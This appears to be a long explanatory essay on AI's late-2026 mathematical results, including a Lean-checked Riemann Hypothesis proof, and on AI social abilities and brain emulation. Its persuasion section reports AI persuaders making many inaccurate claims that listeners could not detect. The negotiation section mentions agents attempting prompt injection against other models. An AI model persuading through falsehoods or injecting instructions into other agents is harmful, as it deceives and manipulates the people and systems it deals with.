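Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula that mathematicians proved in 1896 estimates how many lie below any number x. Bernhard Riemann had already tied the error in such estimates to the zeta function in 1859, and in particular to the inputs at which that function equals zero. These inputs are complex numbers, which have two parts. Riemann conjectured that, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero has a first part of exactly ½. If so, the primes stray from the estimate as little as they possibly can, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains. For x above 2,657, the error would always be less than

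√x × ln(x) / 8π

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and this bound allows the estimate to be wrong by at most 1.1 million. (It is actually wrong by about 38,000.)

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the conjecture. Business Today reports that they had worked on it for about six weeks.

Nobody needed a machine to choose this question. Alpöge also chose the approach, which descends from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov about a simpler relative of the problem. Stepanov's method counts points by finding a polynomial that has a repeated root at each of them. A nonzero polynomial of degree D with a root repeated m times at each of N points must satisfy

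N × m ≤ D

so a polynomial of degree 1,000 with tenfold roots leaves room for at most 100 points. Mathematicians detect repeated roots by differentiating, and nobody can differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge steered the work towards a toy version of the problem that he already understood. From there he and Claude found a substitute for repeated roots, a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X links, or a thousand when X is a million. In his note, quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that it made tens of suggestions as surprising as this one.

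The chains produce one hard estimate about primes. According to *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), the rest of the argument is better understood. The estimate rules out any zero whose real part is greater than ½. Nontrivial zeros are symmetric about ½, so none can have a real part less than ½ either.

By Alpöge's account, a person picked the approach and Claude formed many of the hypotheses within it. Alpöge's employer sells Claude, but he acknowledges the account's limits in a footnote. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he says there that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". His timeline of the work begins with a related result that OpenAI released in October, so another company's model may have supplied part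 of the starting point.

### What the Lean checks establish

Instead of a written proof, Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for mathematical arguments that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the kernel is an older kind of program that applies fixed rules exactly, so one language model was not checking another's work.

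Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI: whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, whether it exploits a bug in the kernel, and whether the formal statement matches the real conjecture. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) matches these questions to the checks that outside groups then ran.

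Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules of the code compile without errors. He also found that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, which matters because anyone can "prove" a conjecture by adding it as an axiom.

A kernel bug is very unlikely, since several independently written kernels also accepted the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that formal proofs establish that two of these kernels can't accept an incorrect argument.

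Only a person can judge whether the formal statement is the right one, because software can't check it against the conjecture someone had in mind. Fortunately, the statement is short: if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The statement also predates the proof by more than a year, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding it to Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.

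On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof. The code also proves a "generalised" version, but Sutherland notes that this covers only Dirichlet L-functions, one family among the many functions related to the zeta function.

### Proof before understanding

Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but can't yet say why. The number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), observes that a proof used to exist only if its author understood it, and that this is no longer the case. His colleague Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one doesn't fully understand. Calegari asks whether Alpöge should have thrown it in the trash instead. Calegari seems to have the better argument, since other people can't start to understand a proof until they have it.

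Calegari is less sure how to divide the credit. He first compared Alpöge to someone who takes a book containing the proof off a library shelf. He then agreed with a reader that this makes Alpöge sound too passive, and said he doesn't know how to judge the achievement.

People have begun to understand the proof, with a lot of help from AI. Alpöge had said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but he later said this was a joke. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines. That is less than 0.5% of the original, so most of what Claude first wrote was unnecessary. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the short version with several tools and found no errors. With help from three companies' models, he has also written a 265-page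 account of the ideas, though several steps still lack a proof that people can easily follow.

Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the hypothesis. On 22 November the institute still listed it as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). A solution must appear in a suitable publication and then gain mathematicians' acceptance over at least two years.

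People have also started to use AI systems as referees. Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof of the same conjecture without AI, and Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Within about eight hours, less time than a human referee would need to read the draft, readers had used AI models to find apparent problems in it. Calegari doesn't take such reports at face value, because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix.

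It is too early to say how original the proof is. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize the problem because solving it should require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The theta-lift chains look more like a new connection. If that is all the proof contains, it doesn't refute the abstraction barrier, the idea that AI systems can only recombine human concepts.

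The timing surprised nearly everyone. A week earlier, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof around 2035, and in July they had expected one in the 2040s. Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" just 35 days before. Claude itself gave a 0.05% probability of a proof within a 40-day window. Experts' opinions about which problems AI can't solve therefore deserve less weight than they used to get, at least in mathematics.

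### Navier–Stokes and the October manuscripts

Two months earlier, in September, OpenAI had claimed to have solved a different Millennium problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI said its agents had found a breakdown when a smooth outside force pushes on the fluid. Business Today, citing The Guardian, reports that the effort cost $15 million and used 10,000 AI systems, or $1,500 per system.

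Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were already working on the problem. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that OpenAI took it up after hearing that rivals were close to a solution. Buckmaster says that OpenAI reached its answer using the approach he and Alpöge had been pursuing with AI tools. Some critics allege that OpenAI used unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its models. OpenAI strongly denies any wrongdoing.

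The dispute affects what the result shows about machines. Suppose there are a hundred plausible routes to a proof and each takes a week to explore. Someone who hears which one is working can skip up to 99 weeks of search, even without seeing the details. If that happened here, the agents showed that they could carry out a very hard proof, but people had done much of the work of finding the approach.

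Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't match the written one. When an AI model translates an argument into Lean, it may repair or replace steps, so the check confirms only the translation.

In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Torres counts 377 separate results, while Understanding AI counts 706. Most came from a single prompt, so they are better evidence than the Riemann proof of what a model can do without an expert guiding it. Many come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. In mid-November Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run his tests on many of them.

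| Result, 2026 | Human share | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI, September) | Disputed | Many find it credible; no formal recognition |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI, October) | Mostly a single prompt | Many have Lean proofs; the rest may contain errors |
| Riemann Hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude, November) | Choice of approach, early guidance | Lean community has certified it; readable account incomplete |
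| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster, November) | Two expert authors, with AI help | No reported check from outside the team |

A system's success rate matters as much as its most famous success, but published successes don't reveal how often it fails. Fixing a list of problems in advance and counting every attempt gives a fairer measure. Google DeepMind researchers did this in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), using 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database marked as open. They settled 13. Eight of those already had solutions in the existing literature, which left five apparently new solutions, or 0.7% of the list. Newer models would surely do better.

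### What officials have confirmed about cryptography

On 2 December the US national cyber director's office, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the agencies did not name the systems affected. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Their account is narrower than the reports that spread in early December, which said AI had broken some of the codes that protect the internet. They call the companies' products "super intelligence (SI) models", but this is a label for the latest AI models and is unrelated to the definitions of superintelligence discussed earlier.

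A day later the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) said it was still confident in the newer codes it has approved to withstand quantum computers. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that the institute will also retire older codes sooner, though it gave no dates.

The agencies link the discoveries to what the newest models can do, so AI almost certainly played a part, but it's unclear how large a part. OpenAI and Anthropic say in a joint statement that their researchers found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models". The companies aren't publishing their methods, so outsiders can't separate the models' contribution from the researchers'.

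An earlier, separate result is easier to judge. In November Anthropic published an attack, developed by Claude, on the mathematics behind two of NIST's newer codes. The attack is asymptotically faster than older ones, which means it is faster for large enough keys. For example, a method that takes 1,000,000 × n² steps is asymptotically faster than one that takes n³ steps, but it is a thousand times slower when n is 1,000 and faster only when n is above a million. Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* reports Anthropic's own caveat that the attack works only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) reports that a group of independent cryptographers found no practical break either.

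Claude Mythos had already found a way to compromise HAWK, another candidate code. That finding had more effect on actual standards, because NIST then dropped HAWK from consideration.

### Research that no program can check

AI systems have done worse on tasks whose results a person has to judge. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both of the resulting studies. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

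Two studies are a small sample, and authors who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. The pattern is still informative because the agents could write and run the code, which people once expected to be difficult for machines, but failed to produce a finished study worth accepting.

In biology, it is unclear how much credit Claude deserves for the best-publicised discovery. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. But a group in Copenhagen told *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If Claude's contribution drew on those findings, the group came up with the hypothesis.

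This repeats the Navier–Stokes dispute, and there will probably be more like it, because scientists now type their unpublished ideas into the same systems whose originality they want to measure. A convincing test would need either a record of everything the model had been given, including its conversations with users, or a question so new that nobody had worked on it.

### Why quick and certain checks matter so much

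Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Lean provides such a test for proofs. One of Sutherland's checkers checked the full 17-million-line proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. At that speed, a single machine could check about 160,000 proofs of that size in a year, while a biologist who tests a crop over one growing season gets one result.

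A proof checker's result is final as well as fast, whereas an experiment can fail because the hypothesis is wrong, because someone contaminated a sample, or by chance. Tests can also favour the wrong theory for a long time. Patel, in *Terence Tao*, points out that Copernicus's model, with the planets moving in circles around the Sun, was less accurate than Ptolemy's, which put the Earth at the centre. A system rewarded for accurate predictions in 1543 would have learned to prefer Ptolemy's model. Copernicus's theory implied a tiny yearly shift in the stars' positions, which astronomers did not measure until 1838.

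Choosing a good question has the slowest feedback of all. Riemann's question proved to be good because it led to hundreds of papers and books over more than a century. That feedback is too slow to train a model due within a year. Fame is a quicker measure available to companies. In *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*, Bumiller reports Tao's worry that companies use AI in mathematics mainly to test their models rather than to help science.

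More intelligence can still reduce the time spent on experiments. Suppose 1,024 explanations fit what biologists know about a disease, and each experiment takes a year. If every experiment rules out half of the remaining explanations, biologists need ten years to find the right one. A researcher who designs experiments with 32 distinguishable outcomes needs two years, because 32 × 32 = 1,024. Ten laboratories running the simpler experiments at the same time might need one year, if no experiment's design depends on another's result. But a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster and runs the same ten experiments one after another still needs about ten years. Finding the answer takes at least a year unless existing data already contain it.

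AI systems can sometimes use past results in place of new experiments. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, and it can predict in minutes many structures that would otherwise take months of laboratory work. Simulations help in a similar way where scientists know the underlying laws well enough. But few fields have such a large and reliable collection of past results, and testing whether a drug prevents dementia still requires giving it to people for years.

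### Alexandr Wang's claim about raw intelligence

Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks these obstacles are nearly all that is left. In a post quoted in *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), he says that AI is already intelligent enough to far surpass people in any subject, but that it still lacks "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". By plumbing he seems to mean connecting models to the tools and data that a job requires.

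He argues that models must be intelligent enough to automate AI research and a great deal else, because AI research is much less demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis, which may be the most intellectually demanding problem that people have ever devised. His precedent is OpenAI's o3 model, which mastered the AIME school competition in December 2024. The hardest AIME problems require more thought than most people's jobs do, yet o3 was still of little use in most of those jobs. He says it lacked knowledge, context and practical skill, and that two years of work on these produced capable coding agents.

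The precedent is a fair point, and the slow experiments described above support the last item on his list. The inference from mathematics to everything else is weaker because it assumes that all problems fall on a single scale of difficulty. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. People find planning a wedding easy partly because they know what will bother other people. Given a jagged profile, one would expect some problems to be hard for people and easy for machines, and others the reverse.

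Machine learning is a good place to test the claim because two of Wang's three gaps are small there. Experiments are fairly quick, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues handled the supporting engineering work. Much of the know-how is also in published papers, which models can read. Even so, the agents' studies weren't good enough. Wang could say the agents lacked the unwritten know-how that researchers pick up from their supervisors. He may be right, but if he attributes every failure to missing know-how, no result could count against his claim. The ability to learn new skills is also part of what most people mean by intelligence, so if a graduate student can acquire this know-how in three years and a model can't acquire it at all, the model lacks more than information.

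The Riemann proof isn't conclusive either, because Alpöge supplied the approach. It would be more convincing if a model found a comparable approach by itself, given only the conjecture and no access to work from after September 2026. Outside mathematics, researchers could give a model and some able newcomers the same reading, equipment and number of experiments in a field unfamiliar to both. Wang's claim would look much stronger if the model learned as much from each experiment as the newcomers did, and if experts who didn't know who had asked each question found the model's questions as worthwhile. On present evidence, the claim is plausible for proving theorems and writing code, but unproven for deciding what to study and whether to believe a result.

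## Social ability compared with people

Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence requires social skills as well as scientific creativity. Social skills matter in practice because few plans succeed without other people. A machine that designed a cheaper reactor would still need investors to pay for it, officials to license it and neighbours to tolerate it. Social skill is also where people should be hardest to beat. If human brains adapted partly to win arguments over food, as Yudkowsky thinks, people evolved for social contests much more than for mathematics.

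Social ability includes reading people, persuading them, negotiating with them, predicting what they will do, and leading groups of them for months or years. AI systems have outperformed champion debaters at persuading people by text, and they now match some of the best human forecasters. Most of the evidence on reading people and negotiating comes from comparing AI systems with ordinary people or other machines. A fair test of leadership would be very hard to run because the results take so long to appear.

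### Reading people and passing for one

In a typical question from a test of emotional understanding, Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor has left, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave each of six language models five emotional intelligence tests ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people.

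The people the models were compared with were mostly students and online workers, so beating their average doesn't show that the models would beat a gifted therapist. Experts or psychological theories also determine the right answers, so a model can partly learn them from textbooks. But the models probably hadn't just memorised the questions, because ChatGPT-4 wrote new ones that 467 people found about as hard as the originals.

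Another part of reading people is theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes or intends. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* mentions a study by Strachan and colleagues in which GPT-4 largely outperformed people on such tasks, while GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 had mixed results.

Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 tests something more interactive. In its standard form, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. To win, the machine has to behave as the judge expects a person to behave. Recent versions have produced very different results:

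| Test | Machine | Length | Judges took the machine for human |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC San Diego | GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 5 minutes | 73% |
| UC San Diego | GPT-4.5, no character | 5 minutes | 36% |
| UC San Diego, repeat | GPT-5, told to play a character | 15 minutes | 59% |
| University of Canterbury | GPT-4-Turbo | No limit | 3% (1 of 37) |
| Speech test | Nine voice systems | Recordings, mostly under a minute | 7–31% |

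In the five-minute games reported in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times out of four when its instructions described a character to play. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that short games favor the machine, and only one of their judges was wrong when there was no time limit. But they used an older model, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the extra time. The same is true of the longer games at UC San Diego, which used GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5.

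*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) repeated the test in Finnish, on the theory that a small language would be harder to fake. Judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The sample is too small to show that they were guessing, because judges who could spot the machine 60% of the time would do this badly in about one experiment in five.

Speech is harder. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,968 judgments of recorded conversations. Listeners judged real English speakers to be human 87% of the time, but judged every voice system to be human less than a third of the time. The systems remembered what the other speaker had said and replied logically, but their regular rhythm, misplaced stress and weak emotional expression revealed that they were machines. The researchers finished collecting judgments in September 2025, so newer systems may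 do better.

Even a perfect score would be little evidence of superhuman social skill. Ben Bergen, one of the UC San Diego researchers, says the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine is, and that the models won partly by making human mistakes. A superintelligence that answered every question brilliantly would fail because it would not seem human. Bergen also doubts that the models could have worked out for themselves how to seem human, since they did much worse without a character that people had written for them.

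### Persuasion

The best comparison with skilled humans is in persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people, whom they asked various persuaders to win over. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The persuaders moved opinions this much further than the control chat did:

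| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the topics a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | Three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Chose the topics, eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Eight more hours, with the AI as coach | 9.7 |
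| AI held to human speed and length | | About 10 |
| AI without limits | | About 13 |

The debaters' incentives included a top prize of £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation. Their coaching tool let them question the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After using it, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about a point, which could have been chance. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect separately and found nobody who was reliably better than the AI.

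The AI's advantage came from volume. A debater wrote about 54 words per message in a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its arguments were therefore about as good as international champions' arguments, or slightly worse per message, since its conversations had more turns. Without the limits, it wrote roughly seven times as many words as a coached debater and moved opinions about 1.4 times as far. In Bostrom's terms, this looks like a narrow kind of speed superintelligence with steeply diminishing returns.

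The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up.

In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by just under 7 pence.

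When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

The setting of the experiments also suited the AI. Everyone typed to a partner they didn't know, and the canvassers had presumably learned to canvass mostly by talking. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

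### Negotiation

A negotiator needs to persuade, hide some things and find out others. In a scenario from *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), the seller will accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer will pay up to $235,000, which leaves $10,000 to divide. Human negotiators consistently settled in the middle. Sellers run by small GPT models often revealed their lowest price early, against their instructions. A buyer who knows that price can offer $225,500 and keep $9,500 of the $10,000.

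The people most often listened and asked sympathetic questions. They used this strategy 30% of the time, while every model used it less than 5% of the time.

Larger models bargain better, but they also tend to give way. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), GPT-4o gained as much as people did but made more concessions, and a purpose-built statistical program beat both. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), all 13 models tested got worse deals when the other side's messages contained clues to its position. The clues should have helped, but the models conceded too much in response to a friendly tone.

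In the largest competition, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then played about 120,000 negotiations against one another. Warm agents reached more deals but gained less from each, while dominant agents gained more. The competition is weaker evidence about AI than its size suggests, because all the agents ran on the same small model, so it mainly compared strategies that people had written. Some agents also tried prompt injection, slipping instructions to the other model into a message, which wouldn't work on a person. A further round against human opponents was unfinished when Vaccaro and colleagues reported their results.

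None of these studies shows how a leading model would do against an experienced diplomat or dealmaker with a lot at stake.

### Predicting what people will do

Forecasting has a better human benchmark, because tournaments have identified "superforecasters" with unusually good records. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

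*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system whose scores were indistinguishable from those of superforecasters on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI might pass them by mid-2027.

Progress since then has been quick. In July the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

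Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, treats such tournaments more as exhibitions than as strict contests between people and machines. Luck plays a part when hundreds of entrants answer a limited number of questions. The author thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's but that its speed makes up for this, since a model can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed the Pope's travels through Vatican newsletters.

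These questions are mostly about public events, on which a fast reader can find plenty of written evidence. Predicting whether a particular colleague will resign next month is different, because the useful evidence is in her tone of voice and in things she said at lunch.

A negotiator or manager also needs conditional forecasts, such as what someone would do if offered a promotion. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there think AI is still behind the top superforecasters on such questions, though they don't yet have a good way to measure this.

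### Whether larger models are better with people

Scaling has improved persuasion only slowly. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues showed 25,982 people messages written by 24 language models. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Their small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, so extra size adds little once a model can do both.

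Conversation gives a larger model more to work with than a single message does. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in Britain talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Their best fit was

shift in opinion = a + 1.59 × log₁₀(C)

where C is the compute used in pretraining and a is a constant. Ten times the compute therefore adds about 1.6 points, and a hundred times adds about 3.2.

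Later training can matter more than scale. Two versions of GPT-4o, believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. By the formula, a developer would need about 160 times the compute to get that gain from scale alone. The 2025 team also trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change minds. When this model chose the best of at least twelve candidate replies from a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the Llama model improved from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

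Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which is widely feared, added less than a point.

The 2026 experiments are consistent with slow growth in persuasive ability. Their AI persuaders, which ranged from ChatGPT-4o to GPT-5.4, moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 11.8 for the better version of GPT-4o in the 2025 study. The comparison is rough because the topics differed, but mathematical ability improved enormously over the same period. A likely explanation is that persuasion, unlike the validity of a proof, depends on the audience. Someone who has held an opinion for thirty years may keep it even after hearing the best possible argument. There may therefore be limited room to improve on the best human persuaders, as there is in draughts compared with chess.

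Other social skills seem to gain more from general ability. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models created more value for the two sides together and were less likely to accept a deal that was worse for them than no deal. Hindustan Times attributes much of the improvement in forecasting to companies scaling up language models. The best systems add other methods, such as combining models from several companies or buying paywalled data. Negotiation and forecasting both involve reasoning about evidence, so a better reasoner should be better at both.

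### Relationships, trust and leadership

Some tactics that work on a stranger for 15 minutes would soon lose people's trust in a long relationship, such as one between colleagues. The 2025 persuasion study estimated that an AI designed for maximum persuasion would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. A listener who catches one false claim in twenty would have about a 29% chance of catching at least one in a single conversation, and a 97% chance over ten.

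Training on quick results can therefore reward changes of opinion that don't last. Developers can measure a change within minutes, but only about a seventh of the AI's effect in the 2026 study survived the following months. Waiting ten months for each score would aim the training better but make it far too slow. Forecasting companies partly avoid this delay by giving their systems only the information available before a past event and checking the answer at once. This works only if the model didn't learn the outcome during training, and no archive records how a person would have reacted to a conversation that never took place.

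Trust and legal standing also limit what a machine can do with people, but neither is a cognitive skill. A patient may follow a doctor's advice because the doctor has advised them well for ten years, and a company director can sign a contract because the law gives directors that power. An AI system could understand people perfectly and have neither advantage. Lacking them would reduce its influence but not its intelligence, so it shouldn't count against a claim of superintelligence. People may also trust machines quite readily. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-written has not been found to make it less persuasive.

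Leadership depends on using all these skills at once and on keeping a group together through setbacks. In 2025 Anthropic let an earlier Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into giving discounts. Current models might do much better, but running a shop with a few friendly customers is much easier than leading a company whose staff have rival ambitions.

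A proper trial would compare AI leaders with excellent human ones, and the results would be very noisy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference δ between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

cases in each group, where σ measures how much results vary from case to case. Suppose firms' annual profit growth varies by 20 percentage points for reasons unrelated to the leader, and a superb leader adds 2. Researchers would need nearly 1,600 firms under AI leadership and as many under people, for a year. Following them for ten years would reduce this to about 160 firms in each group, if one year's luck didn't affect the next, but the AI system on trial would be long out of date by the end.

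## Brain emulation, genetic selection and brain implants

Whole brain emulation, genetic selection and brain implants all build on human intelligence. A copied or enhanced person would therefore start with the social abilities that are hardest to test in machines, such as reading a face, keeping a secret and leading a team. But these methods are slow to develop, because researchers have to experiment on living tissue or wait for children to grow up.

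### Copying a brain

In 2008 Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg published a roadmap for whole brain emulation. It has three stages:

1. Technicians preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices thousands of times thinner than a hair, and photograph every slice in enough detail to show each synapse, the junction where one neuron passes signals to another.
2. Software traces each neuron through the slices, finds its synapses, and estimates how strong they are.
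3. A computer calculates how each neuron responds to the signals it receives, while a robot or a virtual body supplies sights and sounds and carries out movements.

To emulate a brain, neuroscientists would have to know how its parts behave and record enough of them, but they wouldn't have to know how the brain produces intelligence.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation, which only matches a brain's outputs. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary can imitate the writer, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will probably make one up. An emulation would work the same way as the writer's brain, so it would either recall the event or report that it couldn't.

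Researchers have mapped only very small brains completely. The neuron counts below come mostly from Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far | Most advanced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | All of it, since 1986 | Crawls in a virtual body but can't learn |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All of it | Reproduces some feeding and grooming activity |
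| Mouse | 70 million | Pieces of about a cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | 50,000 neurons of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About a cubic millimetre, or a millionth of the brain | Every neuron, in simplified form and with guessed wiring |

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built the fly model. They sent artificial sugar signals into its taste neurons, and the resulting activity roughly matched recordings from real flies. They had to silence most of the virtual brain to stop it interfering, and the model doesn't reproduce flight, courtship or learning.

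In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated all 86 billion neurons of the human brain, but the model was only a rough approximation. The team inferred the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a real one has. The simulation ran on 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120 of natural speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. Schons says the chips spent much of their time waiting for data from one another.

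### Why the worm is still unsolved

The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 for recent maps of small animals. But a mouse neuron has far more branches, and paying people to correct the software's tracing errors costs about $1,000 per neuron. At that price, checking a human brain would cost $86 trillion. Schons calculates that the total price has to fall to about one cent per neuron for a human map to cost a billion dollars. Google's PATHFINDER software reduces the checking people have to do about 80-fold, which would cut the $1,000 to $12.50, still over a thousand times the one-cent target. Other laboratories are trying to make checking unnecessary by giving each neuron its own colour.

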